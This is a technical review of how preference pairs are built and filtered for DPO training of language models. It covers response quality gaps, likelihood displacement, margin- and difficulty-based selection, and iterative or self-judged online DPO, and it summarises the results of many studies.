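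Improving the chosen responses also brought little further gain once they were about as good as the trained model's own. Fine-tuning, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and its gains grew with that model's strength. Even so, the best DPO run with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model beat fine-tuning on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model.

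DPO made the model worse in two of the 21 cases. Both paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behavior.

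*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes the same problem. If both responses in a pair would improve the model, a loss that only compares them still lowers the probability of one of them. The paper's loss avoids this by giving each response a separate target, based on how its reward ranks among the rewards for the reference model's responses to the same prompt. At the start of training with a beta of 0.1, this loss raises a response's probability only if its reward is higher than about 77% of those reference rewards.

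### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove that learning from weak pairs is possible in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each model is a direction in d-dimensional space, and it labels a data point 1 or 0 depending on which side of the plane perpendicular to that direction the point lies. One direction, θ*, gives the correct labels, and a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*. If α is the cosine of that angle, a model with 80% accuracy has an α of 0.81, one with 70% has 0.59, and one with 60% has 0.31.

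Suppose a student with 80% accuracy learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with 70% accuracy over those of a teacher with 60%. On average, each update moves the student along θ_c − θ_r, the better teacher's direction minus the worse one's. Following either teacher alone could mislead the student, but this difference always has a positive component along θ* because the better teacher's component along θ* is larger.

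The difference also contains the teachers' mistakes, which could make the student's own mistakes worse. The student starts to improve if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²)

is larger than the part of the teachers' mistakes that lines up with the student's. Here α_c, α_r and α_0 belong to the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. In the example, the expression comes to about 0.10. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap between mistakes is usually tiny. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student, provided training stops before the teachers' mistakes accumulate.

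The expression shrinks as the student gets better. For a student with 95% accuracy, the useful signal from the same two teachers would be about 14 times weaker. The assumption of random directions is more doubtful, because language models learn from much the same web text and often make the same mistakes. The proof relies on mistakes shared by the student and the better teacher being rare.

### How far do the two studies really disagree?

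The formula from Pan and colleagues can account for the results of Geng and colleagues. Suppose a stronger reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, with the best response listed last. The chosen responses come from a weaker model with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the rejected ones come from a still weaker model with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Imitating the chosen responses would lower the best response's share from 50% to 30%. DPO's solution with a beta of 1 raises it to 78%, because the best response is three times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones.

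The studies also examined different ranges of quality:

| | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Tülu-3-8B-SFT in the main experiments |
| Chosen responses | Best ones far above the model's level | From well below the model's level to well above it |
| Measure of quality | Reward model's score | GPT-4o's score from 1 to 5 |
| Main result | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
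| Effect of a wider gap | Small | Large up to about 0.55, then none |
| Effect of better chosen responses | Large | Small above the model's own level |

The studies may not disagree about the gap. The smallest average gap in the datasets that Pan and colleagues built from UltraFeedback was 1.3 points of reward. Nobody has converted that scale to GPT-4o's, but if 1.3 is already on the flat part of the curve, a wider gap should make little difference.

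The choice of benchmark may explain much of the rest. A gain of 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 alone would raise an average of 11 benchmarks by only 0.8, which is easy to overlook in a comparison of 21 datasets. On the other benchmarks Pan and colleagues report for the same comparisons, improving the chosen responses added between 0.7 and 3.1 points. This is still more than the gap added, but much less than the gain on AlpacaEval 2. The judge model there may be rewarding the style of strong models as well as their substance.

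The quality of the chosen responses relative to the model's own therefore seems to matter more than their absolute quality. Matrenok and colleagues also fine-tuned Tülu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback's original chosen responses, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 18.1% to 9.8%. (The starting score differs from the 12.7% above because the two teams sampled the responses differently.) Pan and colleagues had nearly tripled the score by fine-tuning on UltraFeedback prompts, but they had added newer responses and kept the best, so "UltraFeedback's chosen responses" can refer to very different data depending on who selected them.

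Matrenok and colleagues also trained two models with DPO and three other methods on the UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air datasets, using either the dataset's own pairs or pairs sampled from the model before training. Magpie-Air's responses come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is stronger than both models they trained. Most methods did best with the dataset's own pairs on Magpie-Air and with newly sampled pairs on UltraFeedback.

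A developer who has responses clearly better than the model's own should use them as the chosen responses. If none are available, pairs can still help when one response is reliably better than the other.

### The worst response isn't always the best one to reject

Matrenok and colleagues sampled six responses per prompt and paired either the best and the worst or two at random. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of six lie on average 1.27 standard deviations above and below the mean. The better and worse of two random responses lie on average only 0.56 above and below it. Pairing the best and worst instead of two at random therefore both improves the chosen response and widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so comparing the two methods can't show which change matters.

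Keeping the best response as chosen and varying only the rejected one is more informative. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which rejecting a random response worked about as well as rejecting the worst one.

When many responses are sampled per prompt, the worst one can be a poor choice for the rejected response. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained four models based on Llama 3 and Mistral, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the models' own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. They always paired the best response with the worst. As they increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, results on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or got worse, even though more samples should give better chosen responses.

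They then picked seven points in each prompt's distribution of rewards: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. For each of the four models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one two standard deviations below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a score of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than the conventional method. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the score was 34.6%. No pairing pushed a model below its starting score.

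DPO's training loss fell lowest on pairs of the best and worst responses, but training on those pairs didn't produce the best models. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. An extremely bad response is easy to tell from a good one, so the model can fit the label without learning much about what separates a good response from an average one. Pairs with a very small gap had the opposite problem, and their loss hardly fell.

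In practice, they suggest using the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, however, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 averages about 2.7 below. The rule may work because it avoids the lowest-reward samples, rather than because it selects responses near the two-standard-deviation point.

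With this rule, scores generally rose as the number of samples grew, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored slightly lower with 200 samples than with 100. With 400 samples per prompt, that model scored 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 42.0% when the best and worst of the 400 were paired. But an earlier team had reported 48.2% for DPO using the best and worst of only five samples, so the result with 400 was less than one point higher despite using 80 times as many. The rule mostly prevents the damage that the conventional method does with many samples, and a developer with five samples per prompt can keep pairing the best and the worst.

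This also fits the results of Pan and colleagues, who found that rejecting the worst response worked best. They had only five responses per prompt, so the worst one was probably not extreme.

### Whose mistakes should the model learn from?

Two equally wrong responses can differ in how useful they are as rejected responses. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the chosen responses fixed and changed only which model wrote the rejected ones. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems, then trained them with DPO on 24,248 new problems. In each pair, the chosen response was a correct GPT-4o program and the rejected response was a program that failed at least one test.

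The table shows how often the trained model's programs passed the tests, averaged over four samples for each of 5,000 new problems.

| Source of the rejected programs | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 55.6% | 60.2% | 62.9% | 65.2% |
| None (more fine-tuning on the chosen programs) | 56.3% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
| The model itself, after fine-tuning | 52.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
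| The same model, before fine-tuning | 54.6% | 59.6% | 63.9% | 65.9% |
| Best of the smaller Qwen models | 58.5% | 62.6% | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Pairing GPT-4o's programs with each model's own failures made the two smaller models worse than before DPO. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw similar harm when they paired GPT-4 Turbo's responses with the model's own. Using failures from smaller models improved models of every size. The last row shows only the best of several sources, but all 18 combinations with a smaller Qwen model beat both kinds of self-written failures, and their failures took 1% to 50% as much computing power to generate.

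The advantage was less consistent in mathematics, where some smaller sources did slightly worse than the model's own failures. It also depends on how the model generates its answers. When the 72-billion-parameter model wrote one program per problem by always picking the most likely token, the best smaller source led by only 0.3 points (68.6% against 68.3%).

The harm from self-written failures does not contradict the theorem that DPO with the policy's own responses as rejected is nearly the same as fine-tuning. The theorem assumes fresh, unfiltered samples from the current policy. Cai and colleagues generated the programs once and kept only the failures, so the updates that lower the probability of rejected programs no longer cancel out.

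Cai and colleagues explain the result with near misses. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number gets the key step wrong. A program that returns the largest number, but never anything below zero, gets that step right and fails only when every number in the list is negative. Lowering this near miss's probability also lowers the probability of the part it got right. After a model is fine-tuned on good solutions, many of its own failures may be near misses.

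If so, rejected programs that the reference model considers unlikely should work better. To test this, the team had each source write eight candidates per problem, then selected either more likely or less likely ones under the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model. They kept only problems for which the selected programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. The less likely programs gave better results for every source. With candidates from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, the trained model passed 63.1% of the time when the less likely programs were used and 61.9% when the more likely ones were.

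Low probability alone doesn't make a rejected response useful. Random text of the same length is very unlikely under the reference model, but rejecting it worked hardly better than more fine-tuning for all except the 7-billion-parameter model. Real failed programs assigned to the wrong problems worked better than random text at every model size, and so did the same programs with their tokens shuffled. Some of the benefit therefore comes from contrasting good code with bad code in general, not from correcting a particular mistake.

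These results seem to contradict the finding by Tang and colleagues that offline data works better when the starting model wrote at least one response in each pair. The initial fine-tuning may explain the conflict, because it had already made programs in GPT-4o's style likely under the reference model, so the chosen responses were likely even though another model had written them. Without that fine-tuning, using a small model's failures as the rejected responses would make both responses in each pair unlikely under the reference model, and none of these experiments tested DPO in that case.

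## Which pairs should be left out?

Developers can often improve a DPO model by removing some of the pairs they have built. Mislabeled pairs are obvious ones to remove, but correctly labeled pairs can also make the model worse. Researchers have proposed several rules for finding harmful pairs, and some of these rules contradict each other.

### When the two responses are too alike

DPO can widen the margin while making the chosen response less likely, as policy Q did in the earlier worked example and as Tang and colleagues saw in all their experiments. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is harmless if the lost probability moves to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

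DPO can make a preferred response less likely, even when training uses a single prompt and one-word responses. Researchers asked models whether they would say a certain statement, and used DPO to train them to prefer "No" to "Never". In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 40 percentage points. By step 25, most of the probability had shifted to variants of "no" with a space in front.

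The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and each token has its own list. A token's score is the dot product of the two lists, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" list minus the "Never" list. The subtraction cancels what the two lists have in common, and any other token whose list points in the remaining direction also gets a higher score.

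Suppose the lists are (2, 1) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1.5) for "Yes", where the first number represents disagreement. "No" minus "Never" is (0, 2), which contains no disagreement. Each step in this direction adds 2 to the score of "No", subtracts 2 from "Never" and adds 3 to "Yes". If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, then after three steps they have 47%, almost 0% and 53%. DPO's loss has fallen because "No" has gained relative to "Never".

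For longer responses, the similarity of their hidden embeddings matters too. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The version they use for filtering is

h̄_chosen · h̄_rejected − ‖h̄_chosen‖²,

where h̄ is the average hidden embedding over a response's tokens. Two responses with the same average score 0. If the averages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score is −1. A higher score means more similar responses and predicts more displacement. Computing it takes one pass through the dataset.

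The team first tested a version of the score that used sums instead of averages, training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the fall.

They then tried to use DPO to make two models refuse more harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to about 370 requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. A judge model ranked refusals above other responses, and a reward model broke ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

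When the team kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs, the models refused more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the harm back. Training on fewer pairs also means fewer updates, which could explain a smaller drop in refusals but not an increase.

The high-scoring pairs mostly contained two refusals or two harmful responses. For this task, a developer could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one harmful response, much as Xu and colleagues did when they filtered SafeRLHF. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is usually harmful, and they leave open whether their score helps with general instruction following.

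### Chosen responses the model has outgrown

A chosen response can be better than the rejected one but worse than what the model now writes. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, remove such pairs during training. Before each pass through the data, the model writes one new response y to every remaining prompt. A reward model r scores it, and the method permanently drops the pair if

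r(x, y) > r(x, chosen).

Suppose the chosen answer to the egg prompt is "About six minutes", with a score of 2. The pair is left out if the model's new answer scores 3, but kept for now if it scores 1.

Because each comparison uses a single random response, the filter gets stricter with every pass, even if the model doesn't improve. A chosen response as good as the model's median response has a 50% chance of surviving one pass and a 12.5% chance of surviving three. One that beats 90% of the model's responses has only a 35% chance of surviving ten.

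The team tested this on a dataset of mixed quality, in which the chosen response was the best of 16 samples in half the pairs and the better of two in the other half. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with the filter did about as well as one trained with ordinary DPO on data in which every chosen response was the best of 16.

They also built a dataset from Anthropic's dialogues, taking a quarter of the responses from the original data and the rest from the SFT model. GPT-4o compared the trained 2.8-billion-parameter model with the SFT model. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate from 54.3% to 62.8% for helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% for harmlessness. The filter's reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, so the filter added no new preference labels.

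This rule fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen response matters most. But it would remove many of the pairs of weak responses that Geng and colleagues used successfully.

### Pairs with a clear winner

Labeling errors are more likely to reverse a close comparison than a clear one. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) therefore keep the pairs with the largest margins. They measure the margin both with a separate reward model and with the implicit reward of a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs.

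In UltraFeedback, some pairs have a large positive implicit margin but a strongly negative margin under the reward model. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, also reports that the two margins often contradict each other on the same data.

Deng and colleagues rescale each margin to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as a rough probability that the label is right. They combine the two numbers, p₁ and p₂, as

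p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

If both are 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, the result is 0.5, so a pair ranks near the top only when both are high.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on different selections of 2,000 pairs from three datasets. The table shows its win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

| Pairs used | Reddit summaries | Anthropic's dialogues | UltraFeedback |
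|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest reward-model margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Largest combined margins | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |

Only the combined margin did well on all three datasets. But on the Reddit summaries, even training on 2,000 random pairs beat training on the full dataset by almost 10 points, so part of the gain there may come from training less.

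The evidence is clearer for larger models trained on UltraFeedback and a variant of it with newly sampled responses. In all four comparisons with 8-billion-parameter models, training on the selected 10% of pairs gave better results than training on the full dataset, while training on a random 10% gave worse results. Across these and three other models, selection improved the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.2 to 8.0 points.

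### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also favor easy pairs, but they define "easy" by what the model being trained can learn. They measure a pair's difficulty by the DPO loss of a model that has not trained on that pair. To do this, they split the dataset randomly in half, trained a copy of the model on each half and used it to score the other half. They did this three times, which produced six trained copies and three scores for each pair, and averaged each pair's scores. They then trained the original model on the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easiest to hardest.

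| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO on the easiest half | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO on all pairs | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO on the easiest half | 24.9% | 24.1% |

The scores for ordinary DPO come from an earlier paper. But in the team's own runs with four models, adding the difficult UltraFeedback pairs to the training data lowered the win rate by 9.4 points. Shuffling the easy pairs gave similar results, so their order mattered little.

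Mislabeled pairs would also have a high loss, so the team tested whether they caused the decline by flipping the labels of the hardest 40%. This didn't stop the decline, but the test was crude. If 30% of those labels had been wrong, flipping all of them would have made 70% wrong. A stronger test used a reward model to find and flip only suspicious labels, which raised Mistral's score by just 0.3 points.

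Gao and colleagues conclude that some pairs exceed a model's capacity. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Using a 3-billion-parameter model to choose pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one still helped, but less than using the larger model's own ranking. A developer who trains a new model may therefore have to repeat the filtering.

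### Should the hardest pairs stay instead?

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They compute the implicit margin with a model already trained on preference data and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. This beat training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of their tests.

Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with small margins get more weight in DPO's gradient and therefore produce larger updates. But a large update isn't necessarily an improvement, since a mislabeled pair can produce one too. They also rank pairs by the signed margin instead of its size, so they select the most negative margins first, and pairs of that kind did worst in Deng and colleagues' experiments. The teams used different models to compute the margins, which may explain some of the conflict, but neither set of experiments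 resolves it.

*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues) tries to isolate the effect of difficulty by assuming access to a perfect reward model. Pairs with larger reward gaps consistently gave better results than pairs with smaller ones, especially for small models. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset. This supports keeping clear comparisons, but the trained model can still get a pair wrong when its true reward gap is large.

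### Confident mistakes in mathematics

Such mistakes are the target of Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*. They trained models on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They wanted pairs that produce a strong correction without making training unstable. If p is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the recorded choice, they measure a pair's usefulness as

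(1 − p)² / [p(1 − p) + ε].

The numerator is the square of the gradient with respect to the margin. The denominator is the curvature, which measures how quickly that gradient changes, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. Without ε, a pair with p = 0.1 scores 9, a pair with p = 0.5 scores 1, and a pair with p = 0.9 scores about 0.11.

Without ε, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)/p, which ranks pairs in the same order as their loss does, with the ones the model gets most wrong first. Dividing by the curvature therefore doesn't change the order. The actual score applies the ratio to each response separately, adds the results and divides by the total length, so there the curvature can change the order.

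The method repeats the selection throughout training because the ranking of pairs changes as the model learns. At first, 90% of the candidate pairs are easy, and the method keeps all of them. By the end, only 40% are easy, and the method keeps the highest-scoring 40%. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | All pairs | Random subset | Selected pairs |
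|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 35.5 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 45.1 | 46.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 55.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 69.8 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 71.8 |

The gains are small but consistent. Across five random seeds, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 37.3 with selection and 36.1 without. For the 7-billion-parameter model, nearly three quarters of the gain comes from two contests that together have only 70 problems. The team trained with the NCA loss, which pushes each response's implicit reward up or down separately, so the same pairs might give different results with plain DPO.

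Confident mistakes may be useful here because the labels are reliable. The two solutions in each pair have different final answers, one of which is correct, so when the model strongly prefers the wrong solution, the model is usually at fault. When a judge model labels the data, the same disagreement is more likely to mean that the label is wrong. But nobody has tested the rule and its opposite on the same model with both kinds of label.

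### Is careful selection better than chance?

A selection rule is worthwhile only if it beats a random selection of the same size. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an active method with random selection for online DPO, using a judge that labeled only some of the new pairs and the same number of labels for each method. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then picked the pairs of responses whose implicit rewards differed most.

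The team tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using several judges, including models from the GPT-5 family. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, probably because the current model has just written all the candidates, so even a random pair is relevant to its current behavior. Each cycle of selecting and training also took about 20 times as long.

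Active selection did help one fragile model. When the team trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with the safety model Beaver as the judge, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, while active selection barely changed it. The drop under random selection varied widely between runs, because the model collapsed in some and not in others.

Filtering a finished dataset may still be useful despite these results. The experiment covered only one active selection method, and active selection has to choose pairs before anyone has labeled them. The other rules are applied after labeling, so they can be used to check whether a label looks right.

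Deng and colleagues improved results by filtering newly generated pairs after labeling. They kept 5,000 of 20,000 pairs in each of three rounds, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's final length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.5%, compared with 44.5% when they trained on all the pairs. They didn't compare this with training on a random 5,000 pairs per round, so part of the gain could come from training less.

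### Where the rules agree and conflict

Most of the rules would keep a pair with a good chosen response and a clearly worse rejected one, unless the model has already learned the difference. They conflict most over pairs the model gets wrong.

| Kind of pair | Rules that would usually keep it | Rules that would usually remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar responses of nearly equal quality | Smallest implicit margin | Similarity, largest margin |
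| Clear winner, and the model agrees | Similarity, largest margin, easiest half | Smallest implicit margin, gradient usefulness |
| Clear winner, but the model prefers the loser | Smallest implicit margin, gradient usefulness | Largest combined margin, easiest half |
| Two responses worse than the model's own, one clearly better | Largest margin | Filtered DPO |

Two responses can also be worded similarly but differ clearly in quality. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues produced such pairs by having a stronger model correct a mistake and change little else. A similarity filter would tend to remove these pairs, while a margin filter would tend to keep them.

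*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* argues that a pair's value depends on the model being trained. The changing rankings in mathematics and the different thresholds for small and large models support this. A dataset that someone else has filtered may therefore be a poor fit for a new model, even if every label is correct.

The rules also differ in how much of DPO's simplicity they give up.

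| Rule | What it needs beyond plain DPO |
|---|---|
| Similarity (CHES) | One pass through the data with the model before training |
| Filtered DPO | A reward model, and a new response to every remaining prompt before each pass |
| Largest combined margin | A reward model and a small model trained with DPO |
| Easiest half | Six extra DPO runs, each on half the data |
| Smallest implicit margin | A model that has had preference training, and its earlier version |
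| Gradient usefulness | Repeated scoring by the current policy, and a judge model to sort pairs by difficulty |

The easiest-half rule requires six runs before the final training, and together they process three times as many pairs as one pass of ordinary DPO. Using a judge model to label the mathematics data cost only about $3, because the model labeled each pair once.

Filtered DPO comes closest to the procedure DPO was designed to avoid, since the policy generates new responses throughout training and a reward model scores them. Filtered DPO then throws these responses away, even when they score higher than the chosen ones in the dataset. Morimura and colleagues suggest replacing poor data instead of only discarding it, but they did not test this.

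## Can new pairs be made while the model is being trained?

Iterative DPO labels the responses that the policy generates during training and turns them into new pairs, so DPO learns from comparisons of the policy's current output. Filtered DPO also has the policy generate responses during training, but discards them.

### The loop

A round of iterative DPO has five steps:

1. Sample. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt.
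2. Label. A labeler scores or compares them.
3. Pair. A rule picks a chosen and a rejected response, often the best and the worst, and skips ties.
4. Train. The policy trains on the new pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. Replace. In many versions, the trained policy becomes the new reference model. The next round starts from there.

The last step weakens the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose every round reaches the best policy for the same reward r. Each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so after k rounds the policy is proportional to

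π₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model. This is the best policy for a beta of β/k. In the egg example with a beta of 1, the better answer's probability rises from 50% to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. If the developer kept the original reference model, it would stay at 73% however many new pairs the policy trained on.

*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reference model only when the policy has moved far enough from it. This happens when the two log-ratios of any pair differ by at least 1/β^(1−c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1 and c = 0.5, for example, the limit is 3.2, at which point the policy has changed the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 24.

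### From one round to every step

For a given number of pairs, the policy has to generate the same number of responses whether it does so in one round or a thousand. But if the rounds are frequent, the labeler has to judge new pairs immediately, which rules out most human labeling, and the software that generates text has to load the latest parameters each time.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used two rounds of DPO. The policy generated four responses to each prompt, and the labeler scored each response three times because its scores varied, so each pair took 12 scorings. The two rounds used 3,964 and 6,942 pairs, which required at least 43,600 responses and 130,800 scorings.

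At the other extreme, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that makes new pairs at every training step. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model compared them in both orders to cancel position bias. Each step used 128 pairs, and the policy's behavior changed visibly after about 2,000 steps. By then, the policy had written about 512,000 responses, and the judge had made as many comparisons.

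The model that generates responses for new pairs often doesn't need to be updated at every training step. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, updating it every 10 steps worked almost as well on three of four benchmarks.

Developers can also reduce computation by choosing prompts before the policy answers them. Zhang and colleagues group similar prompts, generate pairs for a few in each group, and then sample more from groups where the policy tends to give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. They also return to groups they have sampled less, so that the data doesn't become repetitive. On models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this cut total computation to about a third with comparable results. Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a different selection method, so the reduction may depend on how the prompts are chosen.

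### A judge model labels the pairs

Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. The smallest version they used, XS, was the policy, and the large version was the judge. Their offline DPO runs used existing human-labeled pairs. People then compared the two kinds of model:

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
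| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

These comparisons changed both the labeler and the source of the responses. A further experiment on summaries measured how much the labeler mattered by keeping the policy the same and varying the labeler's size. The team used Gemini Pro to compare the results.

| Judge during training | Online DPO's win rate against the SFT model | Against offline DPO |
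|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2 S | 86.9% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95.2% | 82.1% |

With a judge no larger than the policy, online DPO improved the model but lost to offline DPO trained on human labels. The difference was smaller in human ratings, which averaged 3.41 out of 5 for online DPO and 3.46 for offline DPO. At least on this task, generating new responses during training did not make up for a weak judge.

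A large judge may help partly by passing on a stronger model's capabilities. Sharma et al. (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where developers often fine-tune a model on GPT-3.5's responses and then use GPT-4 as the judge. They attribute nearly all the gains from the second stage to GPT-4 being stronger than GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses alone worked better than the existing two-stage methods.

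That can't fully explain the results of Guo and colleagues, because a weaker judge also helped a stronger policy. When PaLM 2 XS judged responses by PaLM 2 S on the helpfulness task, the trained policy beat its starting model 77% of the time and offline DPO 59% of the time. This fits Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that good responses are easier to recognize than to write.

They also tested a reward model, trained on the large judge's labels for older responses, as the labeler. Online DPO with this reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with the judge itself. They suspect that the reward model became less accurate as the policy's responses changed. It may also have been a poorer copy of the judge from the start.

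A judge's instructions are also easier to change than a reward model. Asking the judge to favor short or very short helpful answers cut the average length from about 120 tokens to 90 and 40, respectively. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, but all three policies still scored higher than the SFT model, which was rated 3.19.

Online DPO calculates each update as if the pairs were fixed, even though updating the policy changes which pairs it will generate next. *SAIL* includes this dependence in the optimization problem. It uses DPO's link between reward and policy to reduce two nested optimizations, one for the reward and one for the policy, to a single one.

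### The model judges itself

Yuan and colleagues used the policy as its own judge. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. In each judging example, the model explained its assessment of a response and gave a score out of 5. The team kept only examples in which the scores matched human rankings. The fine-tuned model then scored its own responses to new prompts written by a separate model.

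Prompting a model to judge a response differs from using the policy's implicit reward. The prompted model reads the finished response and writes an assessment, so it can give a low score to a response it was likely to write.

| | Accuracy at predicting human choices | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 65.1% | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned on answers and judging | 78.7% | 9.9% |
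| After one round of DPO | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% |

The two rounds of self-labeling made the model a slightly better judge, adding 3 points without new human labels. Most of the total improvement in judging, 13.6 of 16.6 points, came from the examples that the team had filtered with human rankings.

The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are not corrected for length, and responses more than doubled in length over the two rounds. A small human evaluation by the researchers themselves also favored the later models. The models improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, which the researchers take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They expect the gains to level off, but they tested only two rounds.

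Smaller models may not judge their own responses well enough for this method. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried it on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, which gave more than 80% of its responses a 4 out of 5. If each response independently had an 80% chance of that score, all four responses to a prompt would tie at 4 about 41% of the time.

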